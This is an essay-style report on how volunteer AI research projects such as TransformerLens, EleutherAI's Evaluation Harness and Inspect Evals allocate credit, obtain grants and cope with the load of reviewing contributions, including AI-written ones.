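Giving people credit in proportion to what they contributed works fairly well when everybody does the same kind of work, such as writing exam questions. This is harder to do in volunteer research projects, which involve many kinds of work.

If a researcher uses TransformerLens to discover how a small model sorts a list and publishes the result, the library's maintainers, Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson, are not authors, although the study might have taken twice as long without the library. CRediT has roles for software and project administration, but none for maintaining a shared tool over several years, and its roles apply only to contributors to a particular publication. Even the lists that Young and colleagues studied include only 5,410 credits for maintenance, which included code review and finding bugs, compared with 22,476 for things people had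 made, such as code and documentation.

It makes more sense to cite a library and keep its list of authors up to date than to make its maintainers authors of every paper that uses it. As authors, they would be answerable for hundreds of studies they had never read. The 2021 release of the LM Evaluation Harness that Phang and colleagues cite has 17 authors. Someone who became a maintainer two years later gets no credit when researchers cite that release. A project could publish a new citable version every year with the current maintainers named first, although some researchers would no doubt keep copying the old reference.

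Strictly proportional credit also works poorly when a volunteer drops out halfway. Someone who finishes five parts of a ten-part evaluation and then stops replying would get half the credit, but whoever takes over may need as long to understand the abandoned code as to rewrite it. BIG-bench and Humanity's Last Exam avoid the problem by crediting only accepted work, which is clear but harsh on a contributor who falls ill. Smaller projects can divide work into parts that are useful separately, and credit each part when a maintainer accepts it.

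A volunteer who has stopped answering emails cannot approve the final version of a paper, so they should not be listed as an author. The remaining authors should thank them by name in the acknowledgements and offer authorship again if they return in time to read the draft. This takes little effort and may make it easier for someone who felt guilty about leaving to come back.

Negative results are harder to value. A volunteer might spend three weeks showing that a promising method does not work, and so save three colleagues who had each planned to spend two months on it. Crediting the volunteer with the six months saved is more accurate than counting output, which would give them no credit. But six months is a guess, because the colleagues might have noticed the problem in their first week.

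Phang and colleagues found that EleutherAI's members readily shared negative results in chat, and valued this because such results are often missing from traditional research settings. But a chat message earns the volunteer no lasting credit. CRediT's "investigation" role covers experiments whether or not they succeed, but it helps only if somebody writes a paper. The best solution is probably for the volunteer to spend a day writing a short, dated post, and for colleagues to cite it when they explain why they chose another method.

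The rule of giving credit in proportion to effort fails for work done by AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks with little help. A volunteer might describe an evaluation in a paragraph and have an agent write the code and tests overnight. Under the rule, the agent would get nearly all the credit. But *Who Did What?*, a guide from the editing company Scribendi, explains that the ICMJE and the Committee on Publication Ethics do not allow AI tools to be authors, because such tools cannot take responsibility for the work. By the same reasoning, they cannot hold CRediT roles, so the credit must go to the volunteer or to nobody.

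When a volunteer uses an AI agent to build an evaluation, responsibility is a better test for credit than effort. A volunteer who reads the code, checks the answer key and can explain why the evaluation measures what it should deserves credit for both conceptualisation and validation. If the volunteer submits the agent's work unread, they have contributed an idea, and the maintainer who finds the mistakes has done the validation.

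Commit histories cannot show how much of the work a volunteer did personally. Young and colleagues removed 7,066 instances of bots from their data, mostly by looking for account names that ended in "bot", but this method would miss an agent working through a volunteer's own account. Projects could instead ask everyone who opens a pull request to write a sentence about what they personally checked, and base the contributor list on the answers.

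## Money: grants, stipends and bounties for work that began unpaid

Money can give volunteers more free hours right away, because it replaces wages they would otherwise have to earn elsewhere. Authorship doesn't do this, though it may help them get a job later. A common worry about payment is that people who worked for pleasure or for a cause will stop doing so once they have been paid. Economists call this effect crowding out.

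### The crowding-out argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Volunteers do much of their work because they enjoy it or believe in it.
2. Payment weakens those motives, because people come to see the work as something they do for money, or feel that the payer controls them.
3. The project loses more work this way than the payment buys, either while it is paying or after it stops.

Volunteers seem to enjoy their work, but it is unclear how much of their effort depends on that enjoyment. Omidmand and Nosratabadi found a weak correlation between intrinsic motives and recorded effort, corresponding to only about 3% of the variation in effort between people. This may mean that little effort would be lost if payment crowded out enjoyment. But if nearly all contributors enjoyed the work about equally, the correlation would be low even if every one of them would quit without that enjoyment.

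The evidence that payment weakens motivation comes mostly from laboratories. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 experiments. In a typical one, researchers gave people an interesting puzzle, promised some of them a reward, and then watched what everyone did in a free period with no reward on offer. People who had expected money or a prize spent less of their free time on the puzzle. Unexpected rewards did no harm, and praise increased people's interest. However, these were mostly short sessions with children or students, whose situation is very different from that of a volunteer who has maintained a library for two years.

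In *Understanding the Motivations, Participation, and Performance of Open Source Software Developers*, Roberts, Hann and Slaughter (2006) followed contributors to Apache Software Foundation projects over time and found no evidence that payment reduced their enjoyment of the work. Paid developers contributed more than average and cared more about status, but were less likely to need the software themselves. Pay was not randomly assigned, and companies may have hired the developers who were already keenest. The finding is still evidence against a strong version of crowding out, in which a salary reliably reduces enjoyment of the work.

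Very small payments can lead to worse performance than no payment. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) had Israeli students answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who earned nothing per correct answer got about 28 right on average. Those who earned a trivial sum got about 23, and those who earned ten or thirty times as much got about 34. A $20 reward for an evaluation that takes a week to write would probably be trivial too.

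Donations are often small too. *How to Not Get Rich* (Overney, Meinicke and colleagues, 2020) found 25,885 GitHub projects that asked for donations, often to pay for engineering, but no clear evidence that donations changed how active a project was. This is mildly reassuring, since crowding out would predict less activity, but it is bad news for anyone who hopes a donation button will keep a project alive. I don't know how many of these projects ever received enough to pay for a week of somebody's time.

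Most maintainers have had no chance to find out whether pay would spoil the work for them. In Tidelift's 2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers, 60% were unpaid. Tidelift's business was paying maintainers on behalf of companies, so it had an interest in the subject, but Gerosa and colleagues' survey found almost the same share, with 61% of contributors receiving no money.

### A salary, a bounty and a stipend

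A salary pays for a maintainer's time, not for each task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan found that rewards that did not depend on doing a task had no measurable effect on people's interest in it. A monthly payment that lets the maintainer choose the work is fairly close to that kind of reward.

A salary can also pay for work that volunteers rarely do for fun. For *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure*, Linåker, Link and Lumbard (2024) interviewed ten maintainers from nine projects, most with only one or two maintainers. They concluded that funding was an important way to secure time from maintainers and the wider community. They also cite research showing that maintainers of more mature projects spend more of their effort on support and communication. Someone also has to respond to occasional contributors, who in another study they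 cite were 49% of the people but made less than 2% of the code changes.

A bounty pays for one finished task, so it most resembles the rewards that did harm in laboratory experiments. That harm appeared only with interesting tasks, so a bounty may be a sensible way to get a boring job done. Bounties also reward people for submitting work that somebody else must check. If TransformerLens offered $100 for every new model adapter, it would probably get more adapters, but its maintainer would have to test them all. Red-teaming prizes are an even less reliable source of income than bounties, because most entrants win nothing.

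A stipend for a newcomer mainly affects who can afford to take part. The largest source of such stipends in AI safety was probably the Long-Term Future Fund, which collected donations and gave many small grants to individuals. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023, *April 2023*) list what it paid for between January 2022 and April 2023. One person received $1,000 to spend three months learning about technical safety work and testing whether it suited them, and another received $50,000 for six months of study and collaboration with researchers.

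Newcomers have done little unpaid work, so a stipend has little volunteer motivation to undermine. A greater risk is that some will apply mainly for the money. The fund's managers commonly offered new grantees about 70% of their expected industry pay, partly to discourage what the managers called grifters. That seems a reasonable compromise, although it excludes people who cannot live on 70% of their usual income.

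### EleutherAI becomes an employer

EleutherAI reports that its members wrote 28 papers and released ten code bases in the 18 months before it became a nonprofit. By then, two of its founders had left, as had Louis Castricato, who started CarperAI, a lab that trains models on human preferences, and Tanishq Abraham, who started MedARC, which applies AI to medicine. Many other core members had taken jobs elsewhere.

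In early 2023 EleutherAI's remaining leaders announced a nonprofit research institute. They said that doing advanced research on top of a forty-hour week was "unsustainable for most contributors", and that this held EleutherAI back more than anything else. By then, more than twenty regular contributors were already doing research full time. Donations and grants funded the institute. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists the funders as Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, Lambda, Canva and former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman.

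The leaders complained about a lack of hours, and nothing in their account suggests that contributors had lost interest in the research. Someone with only evenings free can love a project and still fail to finish it. If twenty contributors each went from ten hours a week to forty, their combined total would rise from 200 hours a week to 800, and EleutherAI would have to lose more than 60 other ten-hour volunteers before its total hours fell. The ten hours are invented, but the gain would be large on any plausible figure.

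The change also gave EleutherAI more freedom to do safety research. By 2023 other groups were releasing large models, so its leaders no longer felt they had to train their own and planned to focus on interpretability, alignment and how models learn.

They promised that volunteers would remain welcome and that anyone could still join a meeting and speak. The server stayed open, but there are now only about as many regular volunteers as staff (15), and beginners are expected mainly to watch. The 2025 summer programme gave some beginners a way to join projects again.

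Paid staff may have displaced some volunteers by taking the best projects. But the old volunteers also became the new staff, so they no longer counted as volunteers. Interest in language models grew enormously at the same time, which would have brought in more beginners than any small group could teach. EleutherAI does not seem to have published yearly volunteer counts, so it is hard to tell these explanations apart. Its paid staff does not seem to have grown either, although the two figures, more than 20 and 15, may count different things.

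### TransformerLens, two months at a time

At the end of March 2024, the interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom asked Bryce Meyer to take over TransformerLens. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer describes himself as a software engineer with nearly 15 years of experience and no research background. He began part-time in April. Within a month, he and other contributors had dealt with every open pull request, many of them long unanswered, and merged about 30 from about 20 people. He hoped to work on the library full time for at least a year.

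In 2025 Meyer asked on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to fund, for money to cover two months' work on a new way of loading models. Until then, somebody had to rewrite each new type of model inside the library. The new system would wrap the original model instead, so researchers could study many more models.

The appeal asked for $10,000 for two months of Meyer's time and $3,000 for Fabian, a mentee who had already contributed for about a year. If donors met the full goal of $30,000, Meyer could manage the library for the rest of 2025. If the work was full-time, his rate came to $60,000 a year, probably a good deal less than an engineer with his experience could earn in industry.

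Users of the library strongly supported the appeal. One commenter counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on it, including some from Meta, Apollo Research and METR. Neel Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid for two months and disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit. Some months later, Meyer reported that a test version could in principle load almost 5,000 models, up from 200. He also said he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year, but did not name the funder.

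The Long-Term Future Fund had earlier supported people close to the library. In May 2022 it awarded $125,000 to a team of three that included Callum McDougall, who later wrote the tutorials many people use to learn TransformerLens. In February 2023 it gave Bloom $50,000 for six months of interpretability research, and TransformerLens links to the resulting code as an example of the library in use. Both grants were for research rather than maintenance. The fund's payout reports for 2022 to March 2024 end just before Meyer took over, so they would not include any later grant to him for maintaining the library.

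Meyer then had to step back. Larson, a former colleague of Meyer's, began contributing in autumn 2025 and became the main maintainer in February 2026 (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). The finished version came out that April. Larson thanks Meyer and the contributors but mentions no funder, and the library's front page lists none either, so it is unclear who, if anyone, pays for TransformerLens now.

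Larson does not say why Meyer left, so his departure can't be attributed to short grants. Even a few months of pay was useful, though. Meyer's funding ran through the end of 2025, so he and Larson overlapped for some months and Larson could learn the new system. If the money had stopped after the first two months, the library might have been left with a half-finished redesign that nobody understood.

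### AI Safety Camp loses its funding

In December 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave AI Safety Camp $72,500 to pay stipends to participants in its next edition. By early 2024 the camp was so short of money that its organisers were appealing to the public and to former participants.

The camp's supporters thought it was exceptionally good value. One former participant estimated that it cost about a fiftieth as much as MATS, a full-time programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, but thought MATS had more impact. Another, by then at Apollo Research, donated €5,000. Sceptics suspected that funders had good reasons for turning the camp down. They pointed to the small number of published papers and questioned one organiser's judgement of research. The organisers replied that the camp existed to let newcomers try the work, and that few of the benefits would show up as papers from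 the camp itself.

Some alumni donated, and the camp ran again in 2025. Its organisers had complained that the shortage of money left them with too few staff to help project leads improve their plans. The leads offered their time in exchange for a team, so the camp could have continued with unpaid leads and no stipends, but not easily without someone to read applications, check plans and form teams. The lack of money for a few organisers therefore threatened the work of many people who would not have been paid anyway.

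The camp also asked for money at a bad time. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major source of money for such projects, had collapsed in late 2022, and the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards because it had less to give. Its managers estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. In July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and it put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants it would otherwise have made. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, report that the fund's standards peaked around September 2023 and then eased as donations came in.

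| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Total paid | $12.2 million | $5.4 million |
| Paid per month | $760,000 | $490,000 |
| Applications accepted | 37% | 19% |

An applicant's chances could therefore halve from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to the quality of the application. The fund also became stricter about interpretability grants in the second period, because its managers thought other funders and employers now supported such work well. That may have been true of the research, but it was less obviously true of the tools the research depended on.

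### What short grants cost

A volunteer who accepts a grant instead of a salary gives up benefits and security as well as pay. Bergal and colleagues acknowledge that grantees got no health insurance, office or administrative help, and had less security than employees. One of the fund's managers thought self-employed people should earn 20 to 40% more to cover such costs. On that estimate, a grant worth 70% of an industry salary is equivalent to 50 to 58% of that salary.

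Short grants also make income uncertain. Suppose a maintainer lives on two-month grants and has an 80% chance of renewing each one. A full year takes five renewals, so the chance of getting through it without a gap is about 33%, or 59% if each renewal has a 90% chance. The maintainer also has to apply early. In 2022 and early 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days, which is quick for a charity but about half the length of a two-month grant.

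Short grants let a funder try out an unproven person cheaply, stop if the work goes badly, and support more people. Successive grants can also provide steady funding. Zhang and colleagues describe how the fund paid the interpretability researcher Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, during which his team published well-received work on finding understandable features inside language models. Zhang believes Anthropic later hired some of the other independent researchers the fund had supported in this area. The field gained from that, but it is another way for a volunteer community to lose people.

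Grants for upkeep are harder to win than grants for discoveries. Alignment Ecosystem Development is a nonprofit that maintains about 15 websites and other resources for newcomers to AI safety. One of its volunteers, Bryce Robertson, was already working full time and wanted a paid role. The nonprofit received a grant of $99,330, including $66,000 for a year of stipends. One manager of the fund that made the grant strongly supported it, but two others who examined it closely were unconvinced, partly because they thought the group was doing too many things at once. The fund approved it only after a vote. The doubts were fair, but a funder choosing between a new research idea and another year of website repairs would understandably prefer the idea.

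The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is now closing. Its announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, explains that its managers wanted to do other things, and that grants to individuals had often caused legal difficulties for the charity that housed it. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds, which runs the successor, reports that the old fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each on average.

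The new fund accepts applications from individuals at any time, and its grants will typically be below $150,000. Its managers recognise that people who cannot get money in time may choose a doctorate or a safer job, and they intend to reply quickly. But they want to back people who are starting something, so a four-year-old library that needs someone to answer bug reports is not an obvious fit unless its maintainer can describe the work as a new project, as Meyer did in 2025. Maintainers may learn to propose a redesign every year, even when the existing design is good, because they cannot get funding just to maintain it.

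### Whether paid staff displace volunteers

Paying one contributor could lead others to volunteer less, even if the paid person enjoys the work as much as before. The others may decide that fixing bugs is now somebody's job, or resent doing unpaid the same work a colleague is paid $5,000 a month to do. A full-time maintainer can also finish the interesting tasks before volunteers get to them.

None of the cases shows how often this happens. Some evidence suggests that an attentive maintainer brings in volunteers. Larson was pleased with the number of contributions since February 2026, and about 20 people had pull requests merged in Meyer's first month, though much of that month's work was a backlog that had built up while nobody was replying. EleutherAI's experience is ambiguous, for the reasons above.

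The drawbacks of short grants are much better established than the risk of displacement, so that risk is a poor reason to keep a maintainer on them. If a library has many users and its maintainer has a record of answering people, a one-year grant seems better than six two-month ones. The funder could pay for review, documentation and mentoring, and the maintainer could leave some of the enjoyable work, such as support for a popular new model, to volunteers. A newcomer's stipend should come with an end date and a clear statement of whether more money might follow, so that a mentee like Fabian does not spend months hoping for a job that does not exist.

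TransformerLens's maintainers could check their own records for displacement. Meyer took over in April 2024, had full-time funding for part of 2025, and handed over in February 2026. Once the maintainers had marked who was being paid, they could count in an afternoon how many unpaid people had a pull request merged in each month of that period. A sharp fall in the months after the funding began would be a reason to worry, though it would not prove that the funding was the cause, since interest in interpretability was also shifting.

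## Evaluation suites and the work of reviewing contributions

A funder who pays a maintainer is mostly paying for time to check and respond to other people's contributions. Evaluation suites need a lot of this review because a faulty evaluation usually still runs and produces a plausible score.

Inspect Evals, the suite built on AISI's Inspect toolkit, is the best-documented case. It opened in November 2024 as a repository of community-written evaluations. Less than two years later, its maintainers were accepting pull requests only from people they had approved.

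### Why evaluations are hard to check

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe what they learned in three years of developing EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness. They do not think any evaluation is truly trivial to implement, and they often had to ask the creators of a test what they meant. Popular tests also have irregularities that a newcomer could easily miss. In ARC, a set of school science questions, almost every question has four possible answers, but one has five.

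Some choices look harmless but change the score. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and the official method averages over all the questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of 100 law questions right and 60% of 1,000 history questions. It scores 63% if the evaluation averages over questions, but 75% if it averages over the two subjects. A reviewer who saw only the 75% would have no reason to suspect a mistake. On the real exam, this choice shifts results by several percentage points.

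The format of the question can matter even more. Biderman and colleagues found that the open model Mixtral-8x7B got 81% of the ARC questions right when it chose from lettered answers, but 57% when they counted the answer it rated the most probable continuation as its choice. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B did better with the second method, scoring 38% compared with 27% on the first. So a volunteer's score may differ from the published one because of the format and not a mistake, but the volunteer still has to convince the reviewer of that.

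### Five-week cohorts

Inspect Evals started in May 2024 as a handful of examples for users of Inspect, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. AISI then developed it with the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that took over its management. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same tests, which duplicated work and left that work without outside review. More than a dozen people had contributed evaluations by the time of the announcement.

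Arcadia Impact brought in some of its volunteers in cohorts. Abbas and colleagues describe a five-week schedule in which one project manager oversaw five to ten engineers:

1. The volunteers spent the first week getting to know the project.
2. Each volunteer wrote a plan that set out what the evaluation would cover, how it would score answers and how to check it. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before any coding began.
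3. The volunteers wrote the code and opened draft pull requests, which the manager and a peer also reviewed. Working in pairs, they ran each other's evaluations on part of the data.
4. They submitted the final pull request with a report of the results.

If each volunteer took on one evaluation, a manager with ten volunteers had ten plans and ten drafts to read in about four weeks, before the final submissions. Reviewing the plans probably saved time overall, because correcting a misunderstanding is much quicker in a plan than in finished code.

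For the last check, the contributor ran a leading model on part of the new evaluation, and the score had to fall within 5% of the original's reference result. A correct implementation can fail this check by chance. Suppose a model's true score is 60% and a volunteer runs a perfect implementation on 100 random questions. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The result will miss the true score by more than five points about three times in ten, and somebody will then have to look for a mistake that does not exist. With 400 questions this happens about one time in 25, but the run costs four times as much.

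Besides checking scores, reviewers read logs of the runs to confirm that a model or a person could complete the tasks. A broken tool can make a capable model look incapable, which is a serious error in a test for dangerous abilities. Reviewers also looked for models that had earned points by exploiting a flaw in the test. They had to repeat much of this work whenever an evaluation changed, and Abbas and colleagues call the overhead substantial.

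AISI paid for development and maintenance, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the cohorts. By summer 2025 the suite had more than 70 evaluations. Abbas and colleagues concluded that the cohorts had increased contributions without lowering quality, though they did not report how many volunteers finished or stayed on afterwards.

### Three days to answer a pull request

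More contributors meant more pull requests to read. Users and contributors told the maintainers that slow responses were a significant problem, so the maintainers proposed response-time targets, which contributors endorsed. The maintainers would answer a new pull request within three days and any follow-up within 24 hours. They would respond to bug reports within three days, usually with a fix.

In September 2025 Arcadia Impact asked donors on Manifund for help because it no longer had the staff to keep this promise. Based on past experience, it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet the targets more than 80% of the time, and it expected to have fewer than 45. The 68-hour estimate left no time for growth or for urgent requests from prominent users, which sometimes needed an answer within a day.

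The shortage came from the latest contract with AISI. Arcadia Impact had asked to expand from 1.5 full-time posts to 3.0, but AISI's budget was tight and the contract now had to cover value-added tax, so the project ended up with 1.2.

A small loss of reviewing capacity can make contributors wait much longer. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average wait for a finished review is one divided by the spare capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that ten pull requests arrive each week and the maintainers can review twelve. Their spare capacity is two a week, so the average wait is half a week. If they can review only 10.5, the average wait is two weeks, although capacity has fallen by only an eighth. Below ten, the queue grows until contributors give up. Maintainers therefore need some idle time to keep a promise about speed.

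Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 in bridge funding until it found longer-term support. This would raise its budget for September to November from £53,000 to £90,000, enough for about three full-time posts shared among six people, only one of them full time. Without the money, the project would have to stop most reviews and bug fixes or give up much of the management that kept the engineers' work on track.

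Donors gave the full amount, including $10,000 from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, and the last $20,000 from Neel Nanda. A $50,000 grant solved the problem for three months. Hobbhahn thought the project deserved hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars from a large funder, and Nanda agreed that a larger funder should take over in the long run.

In the appeal, several contributors praised the speed of reviews. Jay Chooi, a Harvard student, was pleasantly surprised to usually get one within 24 hours. Anthony Duong reported that five of his six pull requests got a review within three business days, and that the suggestions helped him learn. Arcadia Impact had asked for statements supporting its appeal, so people who had waited a month were less likely to send one. The praise is still reasonable evidence that the maintainers could review quickly when they had the hours, and Duong's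 five out of six is close to their 80% target.

Duong, the programmer who had asked for money on Manifund to work on Inspect, later reported working for seven months instead of the planned two, the last five unpaid. He had 25 pull requests merged in Inspect Evals and 28 in Inspect itself. He gave priority to Inspect and worked on open issues in Inspect Evals when he was stuck or had nothing else to do. Experienced contributors like him are valuable to a project, but each of those 25 pull requests still needed a reviewer.

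### Closing to new code

On 8 May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting new evaluations as code. It had grown from about 90 evaluations in September 2025 to more than 120. Contributors now keep the code for a new evaluation in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it, which the maintainers add to a public register. Existing evaluations stayed where they were.

The maintainers explained that keeping up quality and compatibility in a single package was "not sustainable". One of the two conflicts Inspect Evals describes was between stable results and ease of use. Evaluations rely on other people's software, and their results stay the same only if that software does. But when all the evaluations are in one package, keeping a library at an old version for one evaluation can break another that needs a newer version. In 2025 a new version of a Hugging Face library stopped some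 evaluations from working. The number of pairs of evaluations that could conflict also grows faster than the suite, from 2,415 pairs with 70 evaluations to 7,140 with 120, though most pairs will never cause trouble.

The other conflict was between quality and access. Users wanted reliable evaluations, and the maintainers knew of no easy way to guarantee this without thorough checks. By then, Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required a review of the code's quality, a report on whether the test measured what it claimed to, and an analysis of the logs for each model tried. It recommended using AI agents for this because doing it all by hand was "quite a lot of work". A human maintainer then read the code and might ask for further changes. The maintainers decided that requiring all this of every submission created unreasonable friction.

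They did not mention money when explaining the closure, although funds had been short the previous autumn. The reasons they gave would also apply to a well-funded suite, though more reviewers would presumably have made the checks faster.

A listing in the register takes much less work to review. According to the Inspect Evals register guide, a program checks that the file is complete and points to a fixed version of a public repository. For a new entry, an AI model also reads the code to see whether it runs, fits its description and contains anything malicious. Contributors can appeal to the maintainers if they think a check has wrongly blocked them. The old quality standards are now only advice, and the maintainers planned to show users how far each evaluation meets them.

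This leaves some of the reviewing to users. When Arcadia Impact asked for feedback in 2025, people testing models for the British and American governments complained that they did not fully trust the evaluations and had to check them themselves, which duplicated effort. A register with voluntary standards may well lead to more of this duplication, unless the planned quality information is good enough for users to rely on.

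Volunteers can now publish an evaluation without waiting for approval of every detail, and it stays in a repository under their name, which makes the credit clearer. But they lose the detailed review that several contributors had valued, and they have to maintain the code themselves. If a volunteer loses interest after six months, the register will still point to the old code, and there may be nobody to repair it.

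### Rules on AI use

After the change, the maintainers still welcomed bug fixes and updates to existing evaluations. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* told contributors to expect a review in a couple of days, after an automated first review by a language model. AI-written pull requests have troubled other volunteer projects, but these maintainers encouraged contributors to use coding agents, on certain conditions:

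- A person must review and test all AI-written production code before submitting it.
- An agent may open a pull request only as a draft. The contributor then reads it and marks it as ready.
- Contributors must write their own replies to human reviewers. They may use AI for the first description of a pull request and for replies to comments labelled as AI-written.
- The maintainers label their own AI-written comments too.

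Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for coding agents, repeats the main points. Agents must not reply directly to human reviewers unless their user insists, in which case they must sign the comment with the AI's name. They must also record anything they are unsure about in a separate file, so that reviewers know where to look first.

These rules are sensible for a project that is short of reviewers, because the contributor has to do the first careful reading. The contributor should also be able to answer a maintainer's questions, such as why a scorer ignores blank answers. But a pull request looks the same whether the contributor read it carefully or glanced at it for ten seconds before marking it as ready.

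Some of the checking also had to be limited. The instructions for agents set a budget of $5 per model for the evaluation report and warn against using fewer than 20 questions. At 20 questions, the standard error for a model that scores 60% is about 11 percentage points, so comparing scores would detect only large mistakes. Reading the code and the logs matters much more with so few questions.

### Pre-approved contributors only

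Inspect Evals later stopped accepting bug fixes from the general public as well. UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), released on 25 September, included a notice that the project accepted pull requests only from pre-approved contributors. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, maintained the project by then. The contribution guide still welcomed outside fixes after 8 May, so the rule must have been introduced between 8 May and 25 September. It was still in force in UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November.

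The maintainers gave no reason in either notice. They also did not explain there how somebody gets approved.

Anyone else who finds a fault can open an issue (a public problem report) and upload the logs of a run that demonstrates it. The maintainers use the logs to work out how serious the fault is and what caused it. Volunteers can still be very useful in this way, since someone who notices that a test marks correct answers wrong and sends the evidence has done much of the work of fixing it. The front page also still invites people to list evaluations in the register.

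But the rule removes a route into the project. Matt Fisher joined as a volunteer in July 2024, and by January 2025 he was working under contract as the suite's main senior engineer. A newcomer today would have to impress the maintainers with bug reports or code kept elsewhere. Uploading a log also isn't recorded in the commit history, so people who want public credit have less reason to help.

### EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness

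EleutherAI's suite, the Harness, stayed open to new code. Its contributing guide invites anyone who signs a licence agreement to add evaluations, and it sets no deadline for reviews and no rule on AI use. On 11 May 2026, three days after Inspect Evals closed to new code, the Harness's developers released a new version. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026), in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, list 59 changes and name 26 first-time contributors, who supplied three of the five new benchmarks. Not all of these people were volunteers, since a few account names include companies such as IBM and AMD.

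Outsiders also repaired faults that earlier reviewers had missed. The code for RACE, a reading-comprehension test, had been leaving out the body of the question, and the code for GPQA, a test of advanced science, had corrupted answers that contained brackets. One first-time contributor wrote 13 of the 59 changes, all of them fixes. This is a fair argument for keeping a suite open, because a newcomer may notice faults that a maintainer overlooks in familiar code. Outsiders could still report such faults to Inspect Evals through issues, but its own staff or approved contributors would have to write all the fixes.

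The Harness may be easier to keep open because of its design. Contributors can define many evaluations in a short configuration file, and changing a prompt takes a single line. Inspect Evals has preferred tests in which a model carries out a task with tools, and these often need a sealed-off computing environment that can fail in its own ways. The Harness's developers also have a standard procedure for deciding which version of a test to adopt. Biderman and colleagues give the order:

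1. Use the method that people who train language models agree on, if there is one.
2. Otherwise use the official implementation, if it is clear.
3. Failing that, use the method that people who run evaluations agree on.
4. If there is still no agreement, choose among the common versions, with preference for those in papers by model developers.

They put model developers first partly because developers are harder to persuade to change, and because outsiders often cannot rerun developers' models and have to copy their methods to get comparable scores. This gives companies a lot of influence over how the public measures their products, but the order of priority does let a reviewer and a volunteer settle a disagreement without arguing it from first principles.

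The release notes cover only accepted changes, not how many pull requests were still waiting or how long contributors had waited, so the Harness may have a long queue too. It also seems to depend heavily on one person, since ten of the 59 changes and the release itself came from the same account.

According to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, Stanford University's HELM suite went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, with volunteers looking after it when they have time. Smaller projects could copy this compromise.

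| Suite | New evaluations as code | Pull requests from strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect Evals, November 2026 | No, only listings in the register | No, only from pre-approved contributors |
| Evaluation Harness, May 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| HELM, June 2026 | Only notable ones | Yes, once a maintainer has answered an issue |

Before submitting a pull request to HELM, contributors must open an issue and wait for a maintainer to confirm that the change is appropriate. Maintainers close any pull request submitted without an issue. A maintainer can read a two-paragraph proposal in a few minutes but may need a day to read a finished evaluation, and a volunteer whose proposal is rejected has wasted little work. But the rule only works if somebody answers the issues, and HELM's maintainers promise to do so only when they have time.

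## What AI-written contributions do to volunteer projects

HELM asks contributors for a proposal first, which protects maintainers from having to read finished evaluations they do not want. The time it took to write an evaluation used to protect them too. An evaluation that took a maintainer a day to review had probably taken the contributor a week to write, and few people would put a week into careless work. An AI agent can now write one overnight for somebody who has never read the project's code, but reviewing it still takes a maintainer a day.

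Reviewers could also learn something about contributors from the effort they made. A clumsy first pull request usually came from somebody trying to learn, and a maintainer might spend an hour explaining the mistakes in the hope that the newcomer would return and do better. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collects complaints from blogs, Reddit and a mailing list for open-source mentors about how AI has changed this. (Slop is low-quality AI-generated material, and a DDoS attack disables a server by flooding it with requests.) One mentor used to enjoy reviewing first attempts, mistakes included, but now feels like someone "doing free work for robots". Another could once see from a patch what had confused its author, but no longer can because AI hides the gaps in the author's understanding.

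Reviewers can still look for some signs of good faith. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code-review experience and found that AI authorship alone did not put them off. They wanted a limited change, a reason that made sense for the project, testing beyond the automated checks, and a person who answered questions and would maintain the code later. With newcomers, they cared more about how the person behaved during the review than about the person's profile. But a maintainer learns how someone answers questions only after reading the code and asking some, and by then much of the review work is done.

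### Merge rates in 2025

Afroz and colleagues also tried to measure the effect. They chose 294 popular GitHub projects with steady activity and collected more than 1.2 million pull requests and 800,000 issues from 2023 to 2025. They used a Bayesian structural time series, a statistical model that estimates the normal level and weekly variation of a measure, to predict from the 2023 and 2024 data what 2025 would have looked like without a change. They then compared the prediction with what happened. They defined a one-time contributor as someone who submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a project.

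| | Pull requests, compared with prediction | Share merged, compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All contributors | +6.80% | −1.06% |
| Repeat contributors | +6.91% | −3.45% |
| One-time contributors | +5.84% | −18.18% |

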